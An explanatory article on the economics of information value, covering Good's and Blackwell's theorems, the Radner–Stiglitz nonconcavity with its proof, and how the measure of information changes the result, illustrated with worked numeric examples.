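# When more information lowers expected welfare: the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity and the Hirshleifer effect

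## What is information worth to one person deciding alone?

In economics and decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone expects to do by learning something before making a choice. A farmer may check the forecast before cutting hay, and a patient may have a scan before agreeing to an operation. It seems obvious that neither can lose by looking if the information is free.

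Two results in economics limit this belief. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that, when this happens, useful information must bring increasing returns over some range. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that news released before people have traded or insured can leave a whole community worse off. Information is harmful only in Hirshleifer's result, since Radner and Stiglitz describe how the value of information changes with its amount, and that value never drops below zero.

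The Radner–Stiglitz and Hirshleifer results both build on an older theorem, which shows that free information never has negative value for a person deciding alone. The proof is short but relies on several assumptions, and Hirshleifer's result depends on some of them failing.

### States, signals and beliefs

Suppose that someone must act without knowing a fact that bears on the outcome. Decision theorists call that fact the state. To keep the arithmetic small, let there be two states, 1 and 2, and let p stand for the probability that the person gives to state 2. Before anything new comes in, this probability is the prior. A signal is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state: a barometer reading is a signal about tomorrow's weather because low readings are more common before rain. After seeing the signal the person holds a new probability, the posterior, and Bayes' rule fixes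 what it should be:

P(state | signal) = P(state) × P(signal | state) ÷ P(signal)

Suppose the prior probability of state 2 is 0.3, and a signal that reads "1" or "2" matches the true state with probability q = 0.8 (its accuracy). The signal reads "2" correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and wrongly with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it reads "2" 38% of the time. After that reading, the posterior probability of state 2 is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The signal reads "1" the other 62% of the time, and does so wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so after a "1" the posterior falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

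When we weight each posterior by how often it occurs, the 0.38 and 0.62 cancel, leaving 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is the prior. The same cancellation works for any signal and any number of states, so posteriors always average to the prior. Intuitively, a person who expected the evidence to raise their belief on average would already have grounds to raise it.

### The best payoff at each belief

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, use a small decision problem to show how beliefs affect expected payoffs. The person chooses between a bet on state 1, a bet on state 2, and a safe action.

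| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Expected payoff at belief p | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 3 | 0 | 3(1 − p) | p ≤ 1/3 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 ≤ p ≤ 4/5 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0 | 5/2 | 5p/2 | p ≥ 4/5 |

Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoff from the bet on state 1 is 3(1 − p), which falls from 3 to 0, and that from the bet on state 2 is 5p/2, which rises from 0 to 2.5. The safe action always yields 2. The bet on state 1 is therefore best when p is below 1/3, the safe action is best between 1/3 and 4/5, and the bet on state 2 is best above 4/5. The value function V(p) is the highest expected payoff that a decision maker with belief p can reach, so its graph follows whichever line is highest at p.

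The graph of V falls, runs flat, then rises. Other payoffs would give it a different shape, but the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward. Such a function is convex, meaning that a straight chord between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph.

The theorem follows from the convexity of V alone. Without a signal, the person's expected payoff is V at the prior, a point on the graph. With a signal, they end up at one of several posteriors, and their expected payoff is the average of V over those posteriors. Because the posteriors average to the prior, this payoff is the height at the prior of a chord of the graph, or of an average of chords if the signal has more than two readings. A convex function's chords never lie below its graph, so the value of information, the expected payoff with the signal minus the expected payoff without it, is zero or more.

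At p = 1/2, the person's best choice without more information is to play safe and collect 2. If they learned the state before choosing, they would collect 3 half the time and 2.5 the other half, an average of 2.75, so learning the state is worth 0.75 to them. At p = 1/10 it is worth only 0.25, because betting on state 1 already yields 2.7 on average and learning the state would raise this to 2.95. Learning the state is worth the most, 5/6, at p = 1/3, where betting on state 1 and playing safe yield the same average.

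The theorem concerns expectations formed before the signal arrives, so a particular reading can still be unwelcome. At p = 1/10, someone who learns that the state is 2 sees their expected payoff drop from 2.7 to 2.5. But the news did not hurt them, since without it they would have bet on state 1 and received nothing. An imperfect signal, however, can leave someone worse off in a particular case. A reading that moves the belief from 1/2 to 0.9 makes the bet on state 2 the right choice, but one time in ten that bet will pay 0 where the safe action would have paid 2. The gains in the other nine cases outweigh the loss.

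### Information and the choice it can change

De Lara and Gossner prove that information has positive value if and only if, with some probability, it makes an action that was optimal at the prior stop being optimal. Their "confidence set" is the set of posteriors at which every action that was optimal at the prior remains optimal. For a person who starts at 1/2 in the problem above, this set runs from 1/3 to 4/5. A signal that never moves the belief outside that range is worth nothing, because the person plays safe whatever they see. This is the starting point for Radner and Stiglitz's result.

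The value of a signal thus depends on the available actions as well as on the signal itself. Without the safe action, a person at p = 1/2 can expect at most 1.5, from the bet on state 1. Learning the true state still gives an expected payoff of 2.75, so the value of learning it rises from 0.75 to 1.25. A good safe action therefore lowers the value of full information, though not necessarily that of partial information.

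Extra options sometimes make information less valuable, and *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer 2026) works out when this happens. In one example, a doctor treats a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place, and can either do nothing or put on a cast. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information is of some use. Suppose the insurer also agrees to pay for rehabilitating exercises, a middling treatment that is better than doing nothing for a fracture but worse for a sprain. Information that changes the doctor's beliefs only a little is then worthless, because exercises remain the best choice either way. Adding surgery, by contrast, never makes information less valuable. It is the right choice only when the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place, so it replaces a single old treatment over part of the range of beliefs where that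 treatment was best. More generally, Whitmeyer finds that a change in the decision problem makes every signal at least as valuable, at every prior, exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex.

### Comparing two signals

So far the comparison has been between a signal and no signal. The popular belief is the stronger claim that *more* information is better than less. That claim needs a definition of when one signal contains more information than another, and the statistician David Blackwell supplied the standard one.

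Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Statisticians call a signal an experiment and count losses where economists count payoffs. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for any set of available actions, a statistician using A can achieve every list of expected losses (one for each state) that is achievable with B. The definition doesn't involve a prior, so A must be at least as good as B whatever the decision maker believes about the states and whatever problem they face.

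Nobody could carry out that test by checking problems one at a time, but a usable criterion is whether B is A with noise added. B is a garbling of A if someone can produce it by scrambling the readings of A at random, without looking at the state. Suppose that A names the true state with probability 0.9, and a clerk switches the reading one time in four before passing it on. The message is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, so a signal with accuracy 0.7 is a garbling of one with accuracy 0.9. Green (1981), in *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets*, writes the same operation as a multiplication of matrices. The matrix for B is the matrix that lists the probability of each reading of A in each state, multiplied by a matrix of switching probabilities in which each row sums to one.

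One half of Blackwell's theorem is easy to believe. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that anyone who sees the better signal, A, can always throw information away to reproduce the worse one, B. Anything achievable with B is therefore achievable with A, so A is more informative.

The other half is more surprising. If A is at least as good as B for every decision maker in every problem, then B must be a garbling of A; there is no other way for one signal to dominate another. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two states only and left the general case open. Two years later Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments that have finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof that removed the restriction. Economists now usually state the theorem as Kosenko (2021) does: every expected-utility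 maximiser prefers A to B exactly when B is a garbling of A. ("Prefers" here allows for indifference.)

The 1951 paper also links informativeness to the value function V. A is more informative than B exactly when every continuous convex function of the posterior, calculated from equal prior probabilities, has at least as high an average under A as under B. V is such a function. Garbling pulls the posteriors toward the prior, which can lower the average of a convex function but never raise it. Pure noise is a garbling of any source of information, so it follows as a special case that free information never has negative value.

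Many pairs of signals, however, cannot be ranked. For example, one alarm might never sound in state 1 and sound half the time in state 2, so the state is certainly 2 when it sounds. A second alarm might always sound in state 2 and sound half the time in state 1, so the state is certainly 1 when it stays silent. In De Lara and Gossner's problem, with p = 1/2, the second alarm is more valuable, because certainty about state 1 yields a payoff of 3 and certainty about state 2 yields 2.5. If the payoffs of the two states were swapped, the first alarm would be more valuable. Neither alarm is a garbling of the other, so "more information" has no agreed meaning here, and the claim that more is better applies only to signals that Blackwell's order ranks.

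### Good's argument for free evidence

Philosophers reached the same theorem by a different route. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. His example was a bet on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride and another given that fact and many others. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so Ayer wanted to know why a bettor should use the second.

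I. J. Good, a statistician, replied in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. Write u(a, k) for the utility of action a in state k. Someone who acts at once takes the action with the highest expected utility under the prior:

max over a of Σₖ P(k) u(a, k)

Someone who first makes a free observation, with possible outcomes s, chooses the best action separately for each outcome. Multiply the expected utility after each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and the same cancellation that made posteriors average to the prior leaves

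Σₛ max over a of Σₖ P(k) P(s | k) u(a, k)

The two expressions differ only in the order of summing and maximising. Good's lemma is that a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, because a person who can choose separately for each outcome can still choose the same action every time. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the outcome.

The three-action problem illustrates the lemma. With p = 1/2, state 1 contributes 1.5 to the expected payoff of betting on state 1, 1 to that of playing safe and 0 to that of betting on state 2. State 2 contributes 0, 1 and 1.25 respectively. A person who must choose one action for both states compares the totals, 1.5, 2 and 1.25, and plays safe for an expected payoff of 2. A person who learns the state before choosing gets the largest contribution from each state, 1.5 and 1.25, for an expected payoff of 2.75.

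Ayer had asked why people should use the evidence they already have, and Good's argument might seem to show only why they should gather new evidence. Good answered by treating existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as another observation. It is worthwhile to keep consulting it, "provided that the cost is negligible".

Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note that lay unpublished until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and L. J. Savage included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that, over a long series of bets, the sum of a bettor's expected gains is at least as large with more information as with less. That several people reached the theorem separately is some evidence that it is easy to prove.

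### What the theorem assumes

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the presuppositions of the proof. Each version of the argument relies on premises that ensure a person who has seen the signal can still do what they would have done without it, and get the same payoff.

The information must be free. A person at p = 1/2 who pays 1 for information worth 0.75 loses 0.25. The time, trouble and distress of finding out also reduce its net value, just as money does.

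The available choices and their payoffs must also stay the same when the information arrives. Good's proof uses the same actions and utilities on both sides of the inequality. Green notes that economic models often break this condition, because news can change the prices that a consumer's budget depends on and the amount that a long-term asset will sell for. Suppose the safe action is a contract with an insurer who stops selling it as soon as any signal comes out. If the signal is so weak that the belief stays near 1/2, the person must fall back on a bet worth about 1.5 and is about 0.5 worse off than without the signal.

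We must also assume that nobody else reacts to the information. The payoff table has a column for each state of the world, but it leaves out how a rival, lender or trading partner would respond to learning that the person knows more.

Finally, the person must maximise expected utility and revise beliefs by Bayes' rule. An action's expected utility is a straight line in p. If the person weighs probabilities in some other way, the actions' values can be curves, and their upper edge need not be convex. Someone who reads too much into a signal, moving from 1/2 to 0.9 when Bayes' rule warrants only 0.6, will give up a sure 2 for a bet worth 1.5.

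## Why can a small amount of information be worth nothing?

Free information never has negative value for a person deciding alone, but a small amount can be worth nothing. Economists expect most goods to have diminishing returns. The first glass of water on a hot day, for example, is worth more than the fifth. Radner and Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that information can instead have increasing returns at first. Under fairly mild conditions, the first small amount is worth nothing, or so little that its value per unit approaches zero as the amount does.

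### A choice among three actions

De Lara and Gossner's problem, which has two bets and a safe action, shows how this happens. Let each state have prior probability 1/2, and let a signal match the true state with probability q. At q = 1/2 the signal is uninformative. When q is above 1/2, the two readings are still equally likely, but the posterior probability of state 2 is q after a "2" and 1 − q after a "1".

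At q = 0.6 the signal moves the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4. The safe action is best at any belief from 1/3 to 4/5, so the signal is worth nothing. This remains true until q = 2/3, when a "1" lowers the belief to 1/3 and betting on state 1 becomes as good as playing safe.

When q is between 2/3 and 4/5, the person bets on state 1 after a "1" and takes the safe payoff of 2 after a "2". The bet pays 3 with probability q, and each reading comes up half the time, so the expected payoff is (3q + 2)/2, or 1 + 1.5q. From q = 4/5 onward, a "2" is reliable enough for the person to bet on state 2, and that bet pays 2.5 with probability q. The expected payoff is then (3q + 2.5q)/2, or 2.75q.

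| Accuracy q | Action after a "1" | Action after a "2" | Expected payoff | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe | Safe | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Safe | Safe | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Bet on state 1 | Safe | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | Bet on state 1 | Safe or bet on state 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Bet on state 1 | Bet on state 2 | 2.475 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | Bet on state 1 | Bet on state 2 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

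As accuracy increases, the slope of the expected payoff rises from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.75. Raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.65 adds nothing to the person's expected payoff, while raising it from 0.85 to 1 adds about 0.41. Yet a signal with accuracy 0.65 is more informative than a coin toss in Blackwell's sense, and someone facing a different choice could use it.

### A guess that can move by any amount

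A person who could adjust their action a little in response to a little news would benefit, but by less than one might expect. The small number of actions is therefore not the full explanation.

Suppose that the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds. A forecaster names any number between 0 and 1 and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error. With no information the best guess is 1/2, and the penalty is 1/4 for certain. Now give the forecaster a signal with accuracy 1/2 + θ, where θ is the signal's precision and θ = 0 means no information. Under a squared penalty the best guess is the posterior probability of state 1, which is 1/2 + θ after a "1" and 1/2 − θ after a "0". The error is 1/2 − θ when the signal is right and 1/2 + θ when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

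(1/2 + θ)(1/2 − θ)² + (1/2 − θ)(1/2 + θ)² = 1/4 − θ²

The value of the signal is therefore θ². The forecaster changes the guess in response to any signal, however weak, so every signal is worth something. But the slope of θ² is 2θ, so the marginal value of precision is zero at θ = 0. A signal ten times as precise is worth a hundred times as much. A signal with precision 0.01 is worth only 0.0001, which is 1/2500 of the value of learning the state for certain.

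### Why weak news is worth so little

In the three-action problem, weak news does not change what the person does. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why this is common. If only finitely many actions are worth considering, each is best over a whole region of beliefs. The prior usually lies inside one of these regions, and news that moves the belief by less than the distance to the border leaves the best action unchanged. The exception is a prior exactly on a border, where the person is indifferent between two actions and even very weak news can settle the choice. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes that such exact indifference should not be expected often in practice.

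A small amount of information can be worth nothing even when the decision maker has a continuous range of actions. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, consider a decision maker whose best action lies at the edge of what is possible. An example is a farmer who plants every field with wheat and would plant more if there were more land. Slightly bad news about the price of wheat doesn't change what the farmer plants, so the marginal value of information is zero over a range of weak signals, not only at the point of no information. Similarly, in the three-action problem, a little more accuracy is worth nothing at q = 0.6, even though the signal is already informative.

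The forecaster does respond to weak news, but only slightly, and a slight change to an action that was already the best one brings very little. Suppose the forecaster moves the guess by an amount x toward whatever the signal reads. The penalty falls from 1/4 to (1/2 − x)² when the signal is right and rises to (1/2 + x)² when it is wrong. On average the forecaster gains

2θx − x²

The term 2θx is the forecaster's gain from the signal being right more often than wrong, and x² is what they would lose by moving the guess on an uninformative signal. Moving the guess too far on a weak signal does harm. With θ = 0.01 and x = 0.1, for example, the forecaster gains 0.002 and loses 0.01. The best move is x = θ, so a weak signal warrants only a small move, and the forecaster's net gain is a small tilt in the odds multiplied by a small change in the guess.

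The same holds well beyond squared penalties. De Lara and Gossner call a decision maker "flexible" if the best action varies smoothly with the belief and changes with every small change in belief. They prove that the value of any signal to this decision maker lies between two fixed multiples of the expected squared distance between the posterior and the prior. When the distances are small, halving them cuts the value to about a quarter.

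An insurance problem in the same paper combines these cases. An owner can insure a good against total loss for a premium made up of a fixed fee plus a constant price per unit of cover. Because of the fee, the owner buys no insurance unless the probability of loss exceeds some threshold. Above the threshold, they buy a positive amount, which increases with the probability of loss. Suppose the owner learns whether this probability is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount ε, with each equally likely.

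The information is worth nothing to an owner well below the threshold, because even bad news is too weak to make them buy. An owner above the threshold adjusts their cover by an amount proportional to ε, but the old cover was already nearly right, so the information is worth an amount proportional to ε². Only an owner exactly at the threshold gains in proportion to ε. If ε is one in a thousand, ε² is one in a million, so the owner at the threshold gains much more than the owner above it.

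### The theorem

Radner and Stiglitz found conditions that cover both an action that stays the same and one that changes slightly. Chade and Schlee (2002) restate Radner and Stiglitz's theorem and go through its proof in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*.

There are finitely many states and finitely many possible readings. The precision θ indexes a family of signals. At θ = 0 each reading is equally likely in every state, so seeing it reveals nothing (one reading may still be more common than another). A decision rule is a plan that assigns an action to each reading. The theorem has two assumptions:

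1. The probability of each reading in each state is differentiable in θ at θ = 0.
2. Some optimal decision rule is continuous at θ = 0 and ignores the signal there. As θ falls to zero, the action it assigns to each reading approaches a single action, a₀, which is the same for every reading.

Under these assumptions, the marginal value of information at zero information cannot be positive. Since the value of information is never negative, the marginal value there must be zero.

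Differentiability ensures that the probabilities change at a finite rate as θ rises from 0. The assumption about the decision rule prevents the action from jumping. Both examples satisfy both assumptions. The accuracy of each signal is 1/2 + θ, which changes at a rate of one. In the three-action problem, the person chooses the safe action after either reading when θ is small. The forecaster's two guesses, 1/2 + θ and 1/2 − θ, both approach 1/2 as θ approaches 0.

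### The proof

Write P(s | k, θ) for the probability of reading s in state k when the precision is θ, and a(s, θ) for the action that the optimal rule assigns to that reading. As before, P(k) is the prior probability of state k and u is utility. The expected payoff with the signal is

W(θ) = Σₖ Σₛ P(k) P(s | k, θ) u(a(s, θ), k)

At θ = 0 the person takes a₀ after every reading, so W(0) is the expected utility of a₀. The value of information is W(θ) − W(0).

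Going from no information to precision θ changes both the person's actions and the probabilities of the readings. The proof changes them one at a time. Let the person adopt the new rule while the readings are still pure noise. Expected utility changes by

Σₖ Σₛ P(k) P(s | k, 0) [u(a(s, θ), k) − u(a₀, k)]

This is the loss from reacting to noise. It can never be a gain, because a₀ was the best action when there was nothing to learn, and varying the action with a meaningless reading can't improve on it.

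Now let the probabilities of the readings shift to their new values while the rule stays as it is. Expected utility changes by

Σₖ Σₛ P(k) [P(s | k, θ) − P(s | k, 0)] u(a(s, θ), k)

This is the gain from better readings. To find its size per unit of precision, divide by θ and let θ fall to zero. Because the probabilities are differentiable, the difference in brackets divided by θ approaches a definite rate of change, r(s | k). Because the decision rule is continuous, a(s, θ) approaches a₀, and its utility approaches u(a₀, k) (utility is continuous in the action). That utility no longer depends on the reading, so it comes out of the inner sum:

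Σₖ P(k) u(a₀, k) Σₛ r(s | k)

In each state, the probabilities of the readings add up to one for every θ, so if one reading becomes more likely, the others must together become less likely by the same amount. The rates r(s | k) therefore add up to zero in each state, and the whole expression is zero.

As θ falls to zero, the gain from better readings per unit of precision also falls to zero, and losses from reacting to noise can only reduce the total. The marginal value of information at θ = 0 is therefore at most zero, and since free information cannot have negative value, it is zero.

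The forecaster example fits this. If the forecaster moves the guess by θ in response to a signal that is pure noise, the expected payoff falls by θ². Making the signal right with probability 1/2 + θ then raises it by 2θ², for a net gain of θ². Per unit of precision, the loss is θ and the gain is 2θ, and both approach zero as θ does.

A better signal gives the right reading more often and the wrong one less often. This helps only to the extent that the person acts differently after each reading. When the signal is very weak, they take nearly the same action either way, so it hardly matters which reading they get.

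Chade and Schlee also give a quicker argument for cases in which the best action changes differentiably with θ. By the envelope theorem, a small change in an action that is already optimal has no first-order effect on the payoff. That leaves only the effects of the changes in probability, which cancel at θ = 0. Bagh and Kusunose get the same result, through the same cancellation, without assuming that the best action changes differentiably. They use a more general envelope theorem from Milgrom and Segal (2002).

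Chade and Schlee point out that both arguments work only for a single decision maker. If a rival also reacts to a change in θ, that reaction can have a first-order effect on the decision maker's payoff, because the rival is not maximising that payoff.

### How demanding are the assumptions?

Chade and Schlee are unhappy with the assumption about the decision rule because it mixes the signal, the prior and the person's utility. Someone would have to solve the decision problem first to know whether the theorem applies, even though, as they remark, its conditions look at first like harmless smoothness requirements.

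They therefore look for separate conditions that guarantee it. On the decision maker's side, it is enough that the available actions form a continuous range and that utility is strictly concave in the action, so that a compromise between two actions always gives more utility than the two give on average. Each belief then has only one best action, which changes gradually with the belief. The squared penalty has this property. The three-action problem does not, but it has a single best action at a prior of 1/2, which is enough at that prior.

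The signal must be such that the posteriors approach the prior as θ falls to zero. Differentiable probabilities alone do not ensure this, because a reading that never occurs at θ = 0 might fully reveal the state when it occurs at a small positive θ. With finitely many readings, it is enough to also assume that every reading has positive probability in every state at θ = 0.

De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, show that if the average distance from the prior to the posterior shrinks faster than θ, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero whatever the person's preferences. Neither example above meets this condition, because the posteriors lie exactly θ away from 1/2. In those examples, the value of information starts flat because of the decision as well as the signal. A person who was indifferent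 between two bets at 1/2 would gain from even a little accuracy.

The restriction to finitely many readings excludes most models of learning, in which a reading such as a sales figure or a temperature can take any value in a range. Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to such cases under stronger smoothness conditions. The probability of each set of readings must still change at a finite rate, but the rates must also converge across all readings together and must not grow too large from one state to another.

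The 1984 chapter gives one signal that passes these tests. The state and the signal are both normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is θ. Under a squared penalty, the signal lets a forecaster remove a share θ² of the variance, like the R² of a regression. The signal's value is again θ², so a correlation of 0.1 removes 1% of the variance and 0.5 removes 25%.

### From a flat start to increasing returns

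The zero slope at the start affects the shape of the rest of the curve. Suppose information is worth v > 0 at a higher precision, θ = t. Its value has then risen by an average of v/t per unit of precision. Since the slope starts at zero, it must increase somewhere between 0 and t. Where it increases, each further unit of precision is worth more than the one before.

The same argument explains the word "nonconcavity" in the title of Radner and Stiglitz's chapter. A function is concave if its graph never bends upward, as under diminishing returns. Such a graph never rises above its tangent at the starting point. Here that tangent is the horizontal line at zero, so if the value of information were concave, it could never be positive. The value of information is therefore nonconcave unless the information is useless at every precision.

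The theorem does not determine how far the increasing returns extend. In the three-action problem, returns increase until the steepest part of the curve and do not diminish before accuracy reaches its limit of 1. An S-shaped curve is more typical. Chade and Schlee describe a firm that learns about demand from its own sales. Sales equal θs plus random noise, where s is the unknown strength of demand and θ is the gap between the firm's price and the price at which only random buyers remain. At that price, θ is zero and sales provide no information about s.

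Suppose the firm wants to estimate s under a squared penalty, and that s and the noise are normally distributed, each with variance 1. Seeing the sales figure cuts the variance of s from 1 to 1/(1 + θ²), so the figure's value is θ²/(1 + θ²). Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to that value, raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.3, and raising it from 1 to 1.5 adds only about 0.19. The curve is steepest at a θ of about 0.58, then flattens because there is less left to learn.

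Amir and Lazzati (2016) likewise summarize the literature as finding that the value of information tends to be convex, mainly near zero. Stiglitz said in his 2001 Nobel lecture that, in a wide range of circumstances, "it never paid to buy just a little bit of information".

Increasing returns also affect how someone should divide a fixed amount of effort between questions. Suppose a person faces two separate copies of the three-action problem and can raise accuracy by 0.3 in total. If they split the effort evenly, they reach an accuracy of 0.65 in each problem and gain nothing. If they put it all into one problem, they reach 0.8 there and gain 0.2. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, find the same pattern when someone takes measurements to pick the best of several alternatives. If there are many alternatives and nothing yet distinguishes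 them, it is often better to ignore some than to measure them all equally.

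## Does the nonconcavity depend on how information is measured?

Radner and Stiglitz's theorem assumes that the probabilities of the readings change smoothly with the precision θ and that the person's action does not jump. If either assumption fails, the first unit of information can have positive value. More generally, the flat start might be an artefact of the units, because precision only labels the signals in a family, and a different label would stretch or squeeze the curve of value against precision.

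### When the first unit is valuable

Very weak news can help a person who is indifferent between actions. In an example from Chade and Schlee, a bettor can stake any amount from 0 to 1 on an event with probability one half. The bettor wins the amount staked if the event happens and loses it otherwise. Without information, every stake has an expected payoff of zero, so the bettor is indifferent among them.

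Now suppose the bettor sees a reading that is either favourable or unfavourable. The probability of a favourable reading is 1/2 + θ if the event is going to happen and 1/2 if it is not. The bettor stakes 1 after a favourable reading and nothing after an unfavourable one. They win with probability 1/4 + θ/2 and lose with probability 1/4, so the signal is worth θ/2, and its marginal value is 1/2 even at θ = 0. The theorem does not apply because the best stakes jump to 1 and 0 as soon as θ rises above zero.

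The first unit can also be valuable to someone who is not indifferent, if a weak signal occasionally reveals the truth. Suppose again that the forecaster's loss is the squared error and that states 0 and 1 are equally likely. A test comes back positive with probability θ in state 1 and never in state 0. However small θ is, a positive result proves that the state is 1, so the forecaster moves the guess from 1/2 to 1. The test is worth θ/(4(2 − θ)), and its marginal value at θ = 0 is 1/8. At θ = 0.01 it is worth about 0.00126, over twelve times as much as a two-valued signal with accuracy 0.51.

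Yet a positive marginal value at θ = 0 does not guarantee diminishing returns. This test's marginal value rises throughout, from 1/8 at θ = 0 to 1/2 at θ = 1, because a negative result becomes stronger evidence as the test catches more cases.

Two more of Chade and Schlee's examples differ only in the shape of the noise. Suppose a gauge gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 in state 0, and between θ and 1 + θ in state 1. A reading below θ proves that the state is 0, a reading above 1 proves that it is 1, and any reading in between leaves the belief unchanged. The forecaster learns the state with probability θ, so the gauge is worth θ/4, which rises at a constant rate as θ increases.

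If the readings instead cluster in the middle of their range and thin out to nothing at its ends, the value of information is again flat at θ = 0. In Chade and Schlee's version, a gauge with θ = 0.1 gives a conclusive reading less than 3% of the time, compared with 10% for the evenly spread readings. For small θ, this probability is roughly proportional to θ², so halving θ makes a conclusive reading about a quarter as likely.

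### Counting observations

Many economic models avoid the flat start by measuring information as a number of observations. Suppose someone wants to estimate an unknown quantity s, and each observation equals s plus a normally distributed error with variance 1. The average of θ observations has an error variance of 1/θ, which makes it as informative as the single reading

y = s√θ + noise

where the noise has variance 1. (Half an observation is then a reading with twice the usual error variance.) Chade and Schlee compare this with the model of a firm that learns about demand from its sales:

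y = sθ + noise

In the firm's case θ is the gap between its price and the price at which only random buyers remain. If s is normally distributed with variance 1 and the penalty is the squared error, θ observations are worth θ/(1 + θ), while a price gap of θ is worth θ²/(1 + θ²). The first observation removes half of the variance, the second a further sixth and the third a further twelfth, so returns to observations diminish from the start. The value of the price gap has zero slope at θ = 0 and rises slowly at first.

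Both equations describe the same set of signals. A price gap of 2 is as informative as four observations, and a gap of 0.1 as informative as a hundredth of an observation. The theorem does not cover the sample-size version because √θ has infinite slope at zero, so the probabilities of the readings have no finite rate of change there.

Which version suits a problem depends on what the person gives up to get more information. A researcher pays for each respondent, but a firm that experiments with its price gives up some of today's profit. Chade and Schlee tentatively suggest counting observations when a consumer is learning about the quality of a product, but think this is less suitable for a firm learning about demand. They say economists know "precious little" about how to choose. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, in *The Demand for Information*, are more definite and call sample size the "natural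 units" of information.

Even in these units, the value of information can start flat. In the problem with two bets and a safe action, suppose the prior is 1/2 and each observation is normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. A tenth of an observation is worth about 0.001 and a whole one about 0.11, so ten times the information is worth about a hundred times as much. The smaller sample rarely moves the belief below 1/3, where the person would give up the safe action.

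Chade and Schlee also give an example in which the value of normal samples rises at an increasing rate without end. The person chooses any number a ≥ 0 and receives 2a in state 0 or 2a − a² in state 1. If p is the probability of state 1, the expected payoff is 2a − pa². The best choice is a = 1/p, which gives a maximum expected payoff of V(p) = 1/p.

To find the expected payoff with θ observations, we need the average of 1/p over the posteriors. Write μ for the prior probability of state 1, and f₀ and f₁ for the probability densities of the reading in states 0 and 1. In this example the reading has variance 1 and a mean of 0 in state 0 and √θ in state 1. By Bayes' rule,

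1/p = 1 + ((1 − μ)/μ) × f₀/f₁

The ratio f₀/f₁ averages 1 when the state is 1 and e^θ when it is 0. Weighting these averages by the prior gives the expected payoff:

μ + 2(1 − μ) + ((1 − μ)²/μ)e^θ

At θ = 0 this equals 1/μ, as it should. The 2001 version of Chade and Schlee's paper has 1 + (1 − μ)(1 + e^θ), which is correct only at μ = 1/2, but their conclusion holds at any prior between 0 and 1. At μ = 1/2 the first observation is worth about 0.86, the second adds 2.34 and the third adds 6.35. The marginal value is positive at zero and keeps growing.

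The example depends on payoffs having no upper limit. In state 0 a larger a is always better, so a person who becomes nearly certain of state 0 can choose a very large a. If payoffs had an upper limit, the value of information would have one too, so it could not keep rising at an increasing rate. Accordingly, Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, find diminishing returns in large samples when there are finitely many states and actions. But an upper limit does not remove the increasing returns altogether. Chade and Schlee change the payoff in state 0 to 2a − δa², which cannot exceed 1/δ, and the value of the sample is still not concave when δ is small enough.

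Increasing returns can also appear when information is measured by the number of different sources instead of repeated observations. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that a source that cannot change the decision by itself never makes another source less valuable, and may make it more valuable. Their example has three states, and a safe action is best at the prior. Source A gives evidence about state 1, but too little to change the action, so it is worth nothing alone. Source B gives evidence about state 2 and is worth 0.068 alone, but 0.085 on average after A. B is worth more then because A often makes state 1 less likely, which leaves mainly the question of whether the state is 2 or 3, and B helps answer it.

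### How far beliefs move

The examples so far depend on both the signal and the decision. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte give a condition on the signal alone. The value of information starts flat if the average distance between prior and posterior shrinks faster than θ. Payoffs limit how steeply V can rise or fall as the belief changes, so the value of a signal is at most a constant times this average distance, as De Lara and Gossner show. The value must therefore also shrink faster than θ.

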